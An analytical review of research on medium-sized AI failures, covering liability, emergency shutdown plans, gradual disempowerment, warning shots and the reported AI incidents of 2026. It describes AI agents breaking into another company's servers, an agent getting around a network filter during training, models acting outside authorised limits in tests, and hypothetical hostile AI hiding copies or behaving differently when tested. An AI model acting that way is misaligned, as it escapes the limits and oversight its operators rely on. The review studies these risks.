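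The limits make an AI system less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect businesses and governments to relax them as AI improves and competitors gain from relaxing theirs. They also think that a sufficiently advanced system might persuade people to give it more access, or find its own way around the limits. The limits are therefore more dependable against malfunctions and weaker systems than against the superhuman system that people who worry about extinction have in mind.

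### Planning for an emergency

Recovery plans are useful only if someone survives to carry them out, so researchers who work strictly on preventing extinction have little reason to write them. Gruetzemacher finds that existing work on loss of control is almost entirely about preventing it, with very little on what to do afterwards.

Somani and colleagues write that governments and companies do not agree on which warning signs matter, and that there is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection depends mainly on developers watching their own models. Firewalls and malware scanners may not be enough to contain an AI system, especially if it has already gained control of significant resources. They recommend that developers set rules for when to raise the alarm and hold regular exercises, and that governments protect employees who report dangers.

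Some governments have started to plan for AI incidents. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. But listing these incidents doesn't ensure that a government can respond to them. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which sets out insights from expert discussions, includes the heading "Response capacity exists on paper only".

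Gruetzemacher argues that accidents and hostile AI systems need different plans. He recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, such as trading programs that drain a market faster than people can follow. Stock exchanges already halt trading after a sharp fall, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdown systems. These devices must be easy to reset because they will sometimes go off by mistake. If a thousand sites each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm per day, together they would have about 36 needless shutdowns a year.

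A hostile AI system would adapt, so Gruetzemacher wants people to respond in steps. They would first monitor the system more closely and isolate it, then shut down networks and computing centres, and as a last resort cut off electricity and industrial production. They would have to remove the threat before turning anything back on, since the system might have hidden dormant copies of itself on other devices. Cutting the power could kill many people who depend on medical equipment, so he also recommends stronger food and medicine supplies and backup electricity. These would make a shutdown less harmful, so leaders would be more willing to order one.

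Those supplies would be just as useful in a blackout caused by a storm or a software fault, so they are a safer investment than a plan for one particular kind of AI disaster. Some of the most useful research on medium-sized failures therefore need not be about AI.

### Making companies pay

Courts can discourage harm by making the company that caused it compensate the victims, but only up to what the company or its insurer can pay. A developer therefore has a financial reason to prevent a $10 million accident but a much weaker one to prevent a disaster a million times as large.

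*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes to correct this with punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation. When an AI system causes a harm that the company can pay for, the court would also charge the company for the larger disaster it had risked. US courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement.

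He explains the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. In his example, an AI system that runs a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. Suppose that training and releasing the system had also created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. The punitive damages across all such cases should then add up to a millionth of the value of preventing extinction. Each victim's share is

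S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

where

- N is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate;
- CP is the victim's ordinary compensation;
- CT is the total harm of the kind courts can compensate that the company should have expected to cause;
- EP measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the larger risk;
- EA is the average of that measure over all the injuries that courts can compensate.

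Stix and colleagues assign $550 trillion to extinction, which makes N $550 million. If the victim's compensation is $1 million out of an expected total of $50 million, and EP equals EA, the victim receives another $11 million. If precautions against this injury would have reduced the extinction risk only half as much as average, the victim receives an extra $5.5 million instead of $11 million.

The result depends heavily on numbers that no jury can check. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, N rises from $550 million to $80 billion. The chance of extinction is even harder to agree on, since the reviewers of Carlsmith's argument gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than 750,000. Weil suggests using tests of dangerous capabilities and behaviour to estimate N, but a model that behaves differently in tests would make the estimate too low.

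CT also has a problem. Weil says courts could count the harm a system actually did before its owner withdrew it. But if the system had only a 10% chance of revealing its faults through a smaller harm, the company would pay only a tenth of N on average. To charge the full amount, courts would have to divide by the harm the company should have expected, which is much harder to estimate.

Companies might also learn to prevent the lawsuits without reducing the danger. Weil acknowledges this in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and says it is why the formula must give so much weight to EP. The formula also offers some protection, because if a company halves the number of injuries but leaves the larger risk unchanged, CT falls by half and each remaining injury carries twice the punitive damages. But a company that prevents every injury courts can compensate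 pays nothing, even if its system could still kill everyone.

Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that his liability scheme doesn't work for dangers that give no warning. It would do little about an AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over. Liability would be much more useful if AI failures come in every size. Weil also notes that it has little influence on governments and does not pay for safety research that benefits every company. These are good reasons to combine it with other measures. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which he planned to propose compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

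### Which measures help at which size?

The table compares these measures with two kinds of alignment research. "Partly" means a measure helps with some causes of failure but not others.

| Measure | Small failures | Medium-sized failures | Existential failures | What it competes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on access and permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes, until AI can get around them | Income from more useful AI |
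| Alignment of current systems | Partly | Partly | Only if the methods still work on stronger systems | Researchers and computing power |
| Theory of aligning superhuman AI | Little | Little | Yes | Researchers |
| Repeated testing | Yes | Yes for single programs, less for whole networks | Little | Computing power and testing staff |
| Circuit-breakers and looser connections | Partly | Yes | Little against a hostile system | Money for spare capacity |
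| Emergency exercises and recovery plans | Little | Yes | Only while people can still contain the system | Public money and officials' time |
| Ordinary compensation | Yes | Up to what companies and insurers can pay | No | Companies' funds after a failure |
| Punitive damages for larger risks | Yes | Yes | Only if smaller harms come first | Courts' time and companies' funds |

Limits on access are the only measure that clearly helps with failures of all three sizes, but they are also the one companies have the strongest commercial reasons to relax. Recovery planning is mainly for medium-sized failures, and the theory of superhuman AI is mainly for existential ones. They hardly compete for people, because a specialist in hospital logistics would be unlikely to work on the mathematics of alignment instead. The main competition is between repeated testing and alignment research, which need the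 same engineers and computers.

Some measures conflict even when money is plentiful. If only a few well-guarded companies run the most capable models, those models are harder to steal, but more banks and hospitals depend on the same model. A switch that can turn off a country's data centres would be valuable if a hostile AI system were running in them, but it would also be a serious danger if a hacker gained control of it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who see AI as an ordinary technology should choose fundamentally different safeguards from people who expect superintelligence. Their claim fits choices like these two, but it is too strong for limits on access, which make sense on either view.

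### Should anyone divide AI safety by severity?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reject dividing the field by severity. They define AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under this definition, bias, loss of privacy, engineered pandemics and extinction all belong to one field, and projects compete for funding based on how much harm they are likely to prevent.

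They give two main reasons. The first is that the same cause often produces harms of very different sizes. For example, a language model can write hate speech and explain how to make a bomb because both were in its training data. Second, they think a narrower field would do less good because it would ignore useful projects that were about the wrong kind of harm. If two teams ran nearly identical experiments on today's models, a field devoted to future catastrophes would welcome only the team that wrote about those catastrophes.

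Harding and Kirk-Giannini direct this argument at people who reserve AI safety for catastrophic risks, but it applies equally to anyone who wants a separate field for medium-sized failures. A project that prevents fires in single buildings might also prevent a national blackout, but a field limited to failures that cause at least a billion dollars in damage or dozens of deaths would exclude it. Researchers would waste time arguing about whether a failure was large enough to count. Those in separate fields might also miss a method that works on disasters of every size because they never read one another's papers.

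Harding and Kirk-Giannini also criticise the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. Their criticism is a useful warning for people who work on medium-sized failures, since testing, circuit-breakers and accident theory all come from engineering. Traditional engineers have not dealt with machines that pursue their own goals and try to avoid being switched off.

One worry is that catastrophic risks would get less attention in a single field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority. It would still get funding if it prevented more harm than other work, and they think it shouldn't otherwise. They suspect it doesn't prevent more harm, but they offer no estimate to support that.

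The best reply to Harding and Kirk-Giannini is that judging every project on merit is harder than they allow. People who disagree about how much worse extinction is than a disaster with survivors would rank the same projects differently. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also acknowledge that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that already exist. Even a committee that tries to be fair will therefore tend to favour projects whose results it can measure. A team that halves a chatbot's error rate can prove it within a month, while a team that studies how to control a superhuman AI may have nothing to show for a decade. Setting aside money for the second team could prevent more harm than making both compete for the same grant.

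This reply supports protected budgets, but not dividing the field by how many people a failure might kill. Work needs protection when its benefits are hard to see, and that includes some work on medium-sized failures. For example, a rehearsal for a blackout that never comes looks like a waste of money. It makes more sense to organise research by problem, such as wrong goals, faults, how failures spread and emergency response, with all the researchers publishing in the same places. Funders could then reserve money for neglected problems without first deciding how large a disaster each one might cause.

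## Can medium-sized failures bring extinction closer, or help prevent it?

Medium-sized AI failures may make extinction more or less likely. A disaster that people recover from could leave them less able to survive the next one, in which case even someone who cares only about extinction has reason to prevent the first disaster. Such a disaster could also scare governments and companies into making AI safer.

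### Many small losses or one decisive event?

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to existential catastrophe. In the first, the decisive hypothesis, one sudden event, such as a takeover by superintelligence, ends humanity's prospects. In the second, the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken economies, governments and trust between people. Society eventually becomes so fragile that a shock it could once have absorbed sets off an irreversible collapse.

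In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then brings down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have divided them, so they can't work together to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

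In a healthy society, the same attack might be only a medium-sized failure. Regulators who examine each AI system separately would miss this danger, because it comes from damage that other systems have already done. Kasirzadeh therefore wants regulators in each sector to track how harms build up and share their data, and also wants central control of the most advanced AI.

The last step of Kasirzadeh's scenario is the least convincing. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and answers that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. Connections would help a disaster spread, and irreversible collapse is possible in the world she describes, but she doesn't explain what would stop the survivors from ever rebuilding. World economic output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its earlier level the following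 year, partly because these connections let countries trade and share vaccines.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make a more modest claim in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, which is that such AI could be a risk factor. They borrow the term from Ord, who uses it for anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one, even if it could not cause one directly. A common example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to use nuclear weapons or invent something worse.

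Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI could be a risk factor without becoming generally capable. For example, fear of China's progress could push the United States into a race in which both countries neglect safety and stop cooperating on other threats. They mention that AI could also help people deal with existential risks, but they don't weigh the two effects, so they leave open whether AI has raised the overall risk.

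A medium-sized failure could be a risk factor in a similar way. If an AI agent run by a company in one country blacked out cities in another, the second country might take it for an act of war.

### Losing influence without a disaster

AI might also disempower humanity without any disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's work. Pay for labour equals about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending equals about 70%.

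If AI did nearly all this work better and more cheaply, most people would lose their wages, and therefore their influence over what companies produce. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to listen to workers. The companies could spend their growing profits lobbying against attempts to protect human jobs. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to competitors that put AI in charge.

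Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people remain well off but have little say in what the economy does, and an extreme one, in which AI systems outbid humans for land and energy until people can't afford basic necessities. The economy could grow throughout, so people watching the usual statistics would see no warning.

This argument doesn't require an accident or an AI system that seeks power. Preventing medium-sized failures would therefore do little to stop gradual disempowerment, and there might be no shocking event to make people resist it. Sienicki and Sienicki include gradual disempowerment under r in their formula because it could happen without a catastrophe for civilisation.

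The argument assumes that AI will replace people in almost all work, which it is still far from doing. Countries that rely on oil revenue provide a partial test, since their governments also depend less on taxing workers and so have less incentive to serve them. Many of these countries are autocracies, which supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions may survive the loss of this incentive. No country has yet shown whether they would survive if its people's work also became nearly worthless.

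### Three defences against extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a simple way to connect medium-sized disasters with extinction. They describe three defences. People can prevent a disaster, respond before it spreads worldwide, or be resilient enough that some survive and rebuild. A given danger causes extinction only if it gets past all three, so its probability of doing so is

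p = c × g × e

where

- c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe at all;
- g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global;
- e is the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction.

If c is 20%, g is 10% and e is 5%, the chance of extinction is their product, 0.1%. Halving any one of the three cuts that chance to 0.05%.

The same cut lowers the chance of extinction by different amounts, depending on which number is cut. Taking two percentage points off c lowers the chance from 0.1% to 0.09%, while taking two points off e lowers it to 0.06%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise people to ask which of the three numbers they could halve the most times with the money they have. The first improvements to any defence are usually the cheapest, so a large budget should normally be split among all three defences.

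The formula applies to one danger at a time. A government that halves the chance of a disaster spreading also halves the chance that it kills everyone. This seems to make work on medium-sized failures very valuable for preventing extinction, but the formula doesn't show that the work reduces the risk from a different danger. The table uses invented numbers for two different dangers.

| Danger | c | g | e | Chance of extinction |
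|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs in power grids | 50% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| A hostile and very capable AI system | 2% | 50% | 50% | 0.5% |

Halving any number in the bottom row prevents 500 times as much extinction risk as halving any number in the top row, but the numbers in the bottom row are harder to halve. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a deliberate attacker can anticipate survivors' plans, so food stores and shelters that would work well after a blackout might do little against a hostile AI.

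However, one disaster can weaken the defences against another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced extra flights to land at this one, and the congestion meant that planes had to taxi on the runway used for takeoff.

With the first set of numbers, there is a 1.9% chance that a disaster becomes global and humanity survives it. Suppose a second disaster then has the usual 20% chance of starting during the recovery, but the weakened defences raise g to 40% and e to 20%. The chance that a second disaster starts and causes extinction would then be 1.6%. The whole sequence would have about a 0.03% chance of happening, which adds nearly a third to the original 0.1% chance of extinction. If the first disaster did no damage to the defences, the sequence would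 have only about a 0.002% chance.

Smaller failures could matter for the same reason. If a failure made governments less willing to cooperate, and this raised c, g and e by a tenth each, p would rise by a third.

### Have recoverable disasters led to collapse?

History supports the idea that societies can gradually lose resilience. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues studied hundreds of pre-modern states and found that the risk of a state ending rose over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. This fits the accumulative hypothesis, but the end of a state often meant new rulers rather than a ruined population.

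There is also good evidence that one disaster can help cause a much larger one. The Nazi party won under 3% of the German vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, after the Great Depression had put millions out of work. Economies recovered from the Depression, but it helped bring to power the government that started the Second World War.

There is much less evidence for the final step, from a very large disaster to permanent collapse. Germany and Japan were rich countries again within a few decades of the Second World War. Modern societies have also withstood sudden failures of technology. In August 2003, a software fault hid a growing problem from the operators of an Ohio power company, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. The two governments' joint investigation cited estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. Anderson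 and Bell, in *Lights Out* (2012), estimated that it caused about 90 deaths in New York City. Both the cost and the death toll make it a medium-sized failure, yet most people had power again within two days.

None of these societies depended on AI for much of their work, so the record is a weak guide to a future in which people have forgotten how to run a hospital or a port without AI. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider it an open question how likely civilisation would be to recover from a collapse. For now, the best reason to think medium-sized failures could contribute to extinction is that they might lead to war or end cooperation between governments.

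### When do accidents change the rules?

A medium-sized failure could also make extinction less likely if it is a warning shot, meaning it is harmful enough to notice and small enough to learn from. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, think accidents are one of the few ways humanity might come to ban dangerous AI research. An accident could convince people that the danger is real and give rival governments something specific to agree on, such as a ban on whatever ability caused it.

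They think a ban is more likely if the accident is large, AI is clearly the cause, and there is no easy way to fix the system. But larger accidents are also rarer. Suppose that over the next decade an accident that kills at least 100 people has a 50% chance of happening and, if it does, a 1% chance of leading to a ban. Suppose the figures are 5% and 20% for an accident that kills at least 10,000, and 0.5% and 90% for one that kills at least a million. The chance of getting a ban from each is then 0.5%, 1% and 0.45%. On these invented numbers, a ban is most likely to come from an accident in the middle of the medium range, but there probably won't be a ban at all.

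Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite as precedents the *Hindenburg* airship, which burned in 1937, and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. They say that nobody has built a nuclear power plant from scratch in the United States since then, though the accident injured no one. Both precedents are weaker than they look, because airships were already losing passengers to aeroplanes, and American orders for reactors had collapsed in the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. The accidents probably hastened these declines more than they caused them.

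Accidents have a better record of changing how people use a technology. Within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees credits the institute with making the plants much safer. The companies cooperated because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against them all.

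US aviation oversight changed only after several disasters. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, but Congress did not create a new federal aviation agency until 1958, after military jets had hit two more airliners. The 2003 blackout led Congress to make power grid reliability standards compulsory in 2005. The industry already had voluntary standards and had been asking for a law to enforce them.

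In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland found that earthquakes led to more new policy than hurricanes did, because scientists and engineers had organised around earthquakes and had proposals ready. If AI is similar, the response to a warning shot will depend on whether someone has already drafted the rules.

Many deaths are not enough by themselves to make governments ban what causes them. As Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out, car crashes kill over a million people a year and air pollution kills millions, yet governments have banned neither cars nor most sources of pollution. These deaths are spread out and familiar. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a warning shot works best when it makes a strong impression, happens suddenly, surprises people and comes early enough for them to act on it.

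### What followed the 2026 incidents?

The AI incidents of summer 2026 were a small check on these ideas. They were surprising and AI was clearly involved, but they killed nobody, and companies could blame badly built tests. The theory therefore predicts a limited response, and the response had indeed been limited by early October.

The clearest effects were inside the companies responsible. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

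OpenAI paused training again in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to a new incident in which an agent got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) reports that the company dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. The tests were the direct cause, but OpenAI had more reason to take them seriously because it had just broken into another firm's servers.

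The government response is harder to trace to the incidents. Senator Josh Hawley's investigation is a direct result of the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, September 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is also investigating several AI companies, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) reports that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

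On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an agreement on AI safety at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The incidents probably helped bring it about, but so did the models' growing power. On 1 September, OpenAI had said that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach the "critical" level of danger in the company's cybersecurity rules. Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

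No legislature appears to have passed a law in response by early October. New York had finalised its RAISE Act by April, months before the breach. In Europe, the main legal change of the summer was a law that postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The European Commission had proposed that law in 2025, so the incidents did not cause it either.

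The incidents therefore led to a few weeks of delay, one new investigation and perhaps part of a voluntary agreement. That is a lot for failures that hurt nobody, and it is evidence that near misses can change companies' behaviour. The agreement could become important if the outside auditors have real power, as the nuclear industry's inspectors did.

### Why people may learn too little

The reaction faded quickly in one respect, since OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports on AISI's trials of an early version with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In simulations, this version completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't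 apply to the version customers get, which has safeguards, but they suggest that the newer model had not become less inclined to act outside its limits.

More generally, people may fix the symptom and leave the cause in place. Bouke's model implies that sealing test environments properly will give a company fewer incidents, and so less warning, even if its agents try to escape just as often.

People can also get used to warnings. CSET's *AI Accidents* notes that before some disasters, people ignored known risks or failed to make obvious fixes. For example, engineers found damaged seals after several space shuttle flights, but each shuttle had come home safely, so managers came to accept the damage as normal until a seal failure destroyed *Challenger* in 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* expects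 the same to happen with AI warnings, since people often have a reason to ignore a warning if nothing terrible follows at once.

Some sceptics would not change their minds much even after a striking warning. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a study of people who disagreed about AI risk. When asked how they would react if evaluators found an AI system that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, the sceptics said they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. That tenfold increase could justify much more spending on safety, but it is unlikely to make someone support a worldwide ban.

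People could also draw the wrong lesson from a failure. A government that saw AI agents break into a well-defended company might decide it needed such agents before its rivals got them.

The most serious limitation is that people may learn little about strong systems from the failures of weak ones. The agents of 2026 left messages about what they were doing, and a very capable system that hid its goals would not. If people responded to clumsy attempts by training AI not to make clumsy attempts, they might feel safer while the danger grew. They could still benefit, because investigators, alarms and emergency powers set up after a small failure would already be in place for a larger one.

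Holly Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, criticises people in AI safety who say they can only hope for warning shots. She campaigns for a pause in AI development and would welcome the political change they have in mind, but she refuses to hope for a disaster because the whole purpose of her work is to prevent disasters. She also rejects the belief that people who see a disaster will realise that the safety movement was right and do what it suggests. History supports her on this point, because accidents that changed the law usually did so after people who wanted the change had spent years preparing for it.

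### The climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take the idea of useful small failures much further in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025). They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her from eventually falling, so giving it to her could mean that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

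They argue that AI safety may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises.

1. A safety failure will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures lead us to expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. If doing something will probably make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to safety in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous over time.

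Suppose a failure today would kill 10,000 people, and the toll would grow tenfold with each year of delay. A safety measure that delayed the failure by two years would raise the toll to a million. To lower expected deaths, the measure would need more than a 99% chance of preventing the failure altogether. If the toll only doubled each year, it would reach 40,000, and a chance above 75% would be enough. The argument depends heavily on how fast AI becomes more dangerous.

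Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires precision, while causing damage doesn't. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance, and a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI was powerful enough. These are good reasons to doubt that AI will ever be perfectly safe, but they don't make failure certain.

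A second reply is that people can limit the damage when AI fails, as a net would in a fall. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary measures of this kind can be valuable, such as an antiviral drug for a virus that AI is about to release. They also concede that some measures both prevent failures and reduce the harm they do. Handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber up, and she could also grab them if she fell. Limits on what an AI system can access similarly make failures both rarer and smaller.

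The third reply, called holism, is that later failures matter too, not just the first. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. If someone saves the village, the first successful attack will be the larger one on the town, but saving the village is still right. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the example, but answer that nobody can be certain a later AI disaster will happen regardless, and that an early failure might make it less likely. They add that if AI looks safe, investors may put more money into it and bring the final disaster forward.

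The argument for allowing early failures works only if they are effective warning shots. A climber with broken bones stops climbing, but AI companies may keep developing AI after a failure. If they continue as if nothing had happened, allowing the first failure only adds its victims to those of the next one. Evidence from 2026 indicates that early failures delayed companies by weeks.

An early failure that killed exactly 10,000 people would lower the expected number of deaths if it gave people just over a 1% chance of learning how to prevent a later one that would kill a million. But nobody can choose how large the early failure will be. With a tail exponent of 0.5, a failure that kills at least 10,000 people has a 10% chance of killing at least a million. If we cap the toll at eight billion, the average is about 18 million. The early failure could also start a war or damage the defences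 that people would need later.

Letting people die as a lesson to others would also wrong the victims, who never agreed to it. It isn't necessary either, because people can learn from tests, near misses and accidents in other industries. The companies that paused in 2026 did so after failures that killed nobody.

One reader of the paper objects on LessWrong that the main safety measure many people want is to pause or halt the development of more powerful AI. A pause, unlike chalk, keeps the climber close to the ground. Cappelen and colleagues also mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. If they are right that failure is certain and gets worse as AI becomes more powerful, that is a much better reason to limit AI's power than to leave out safeguards.
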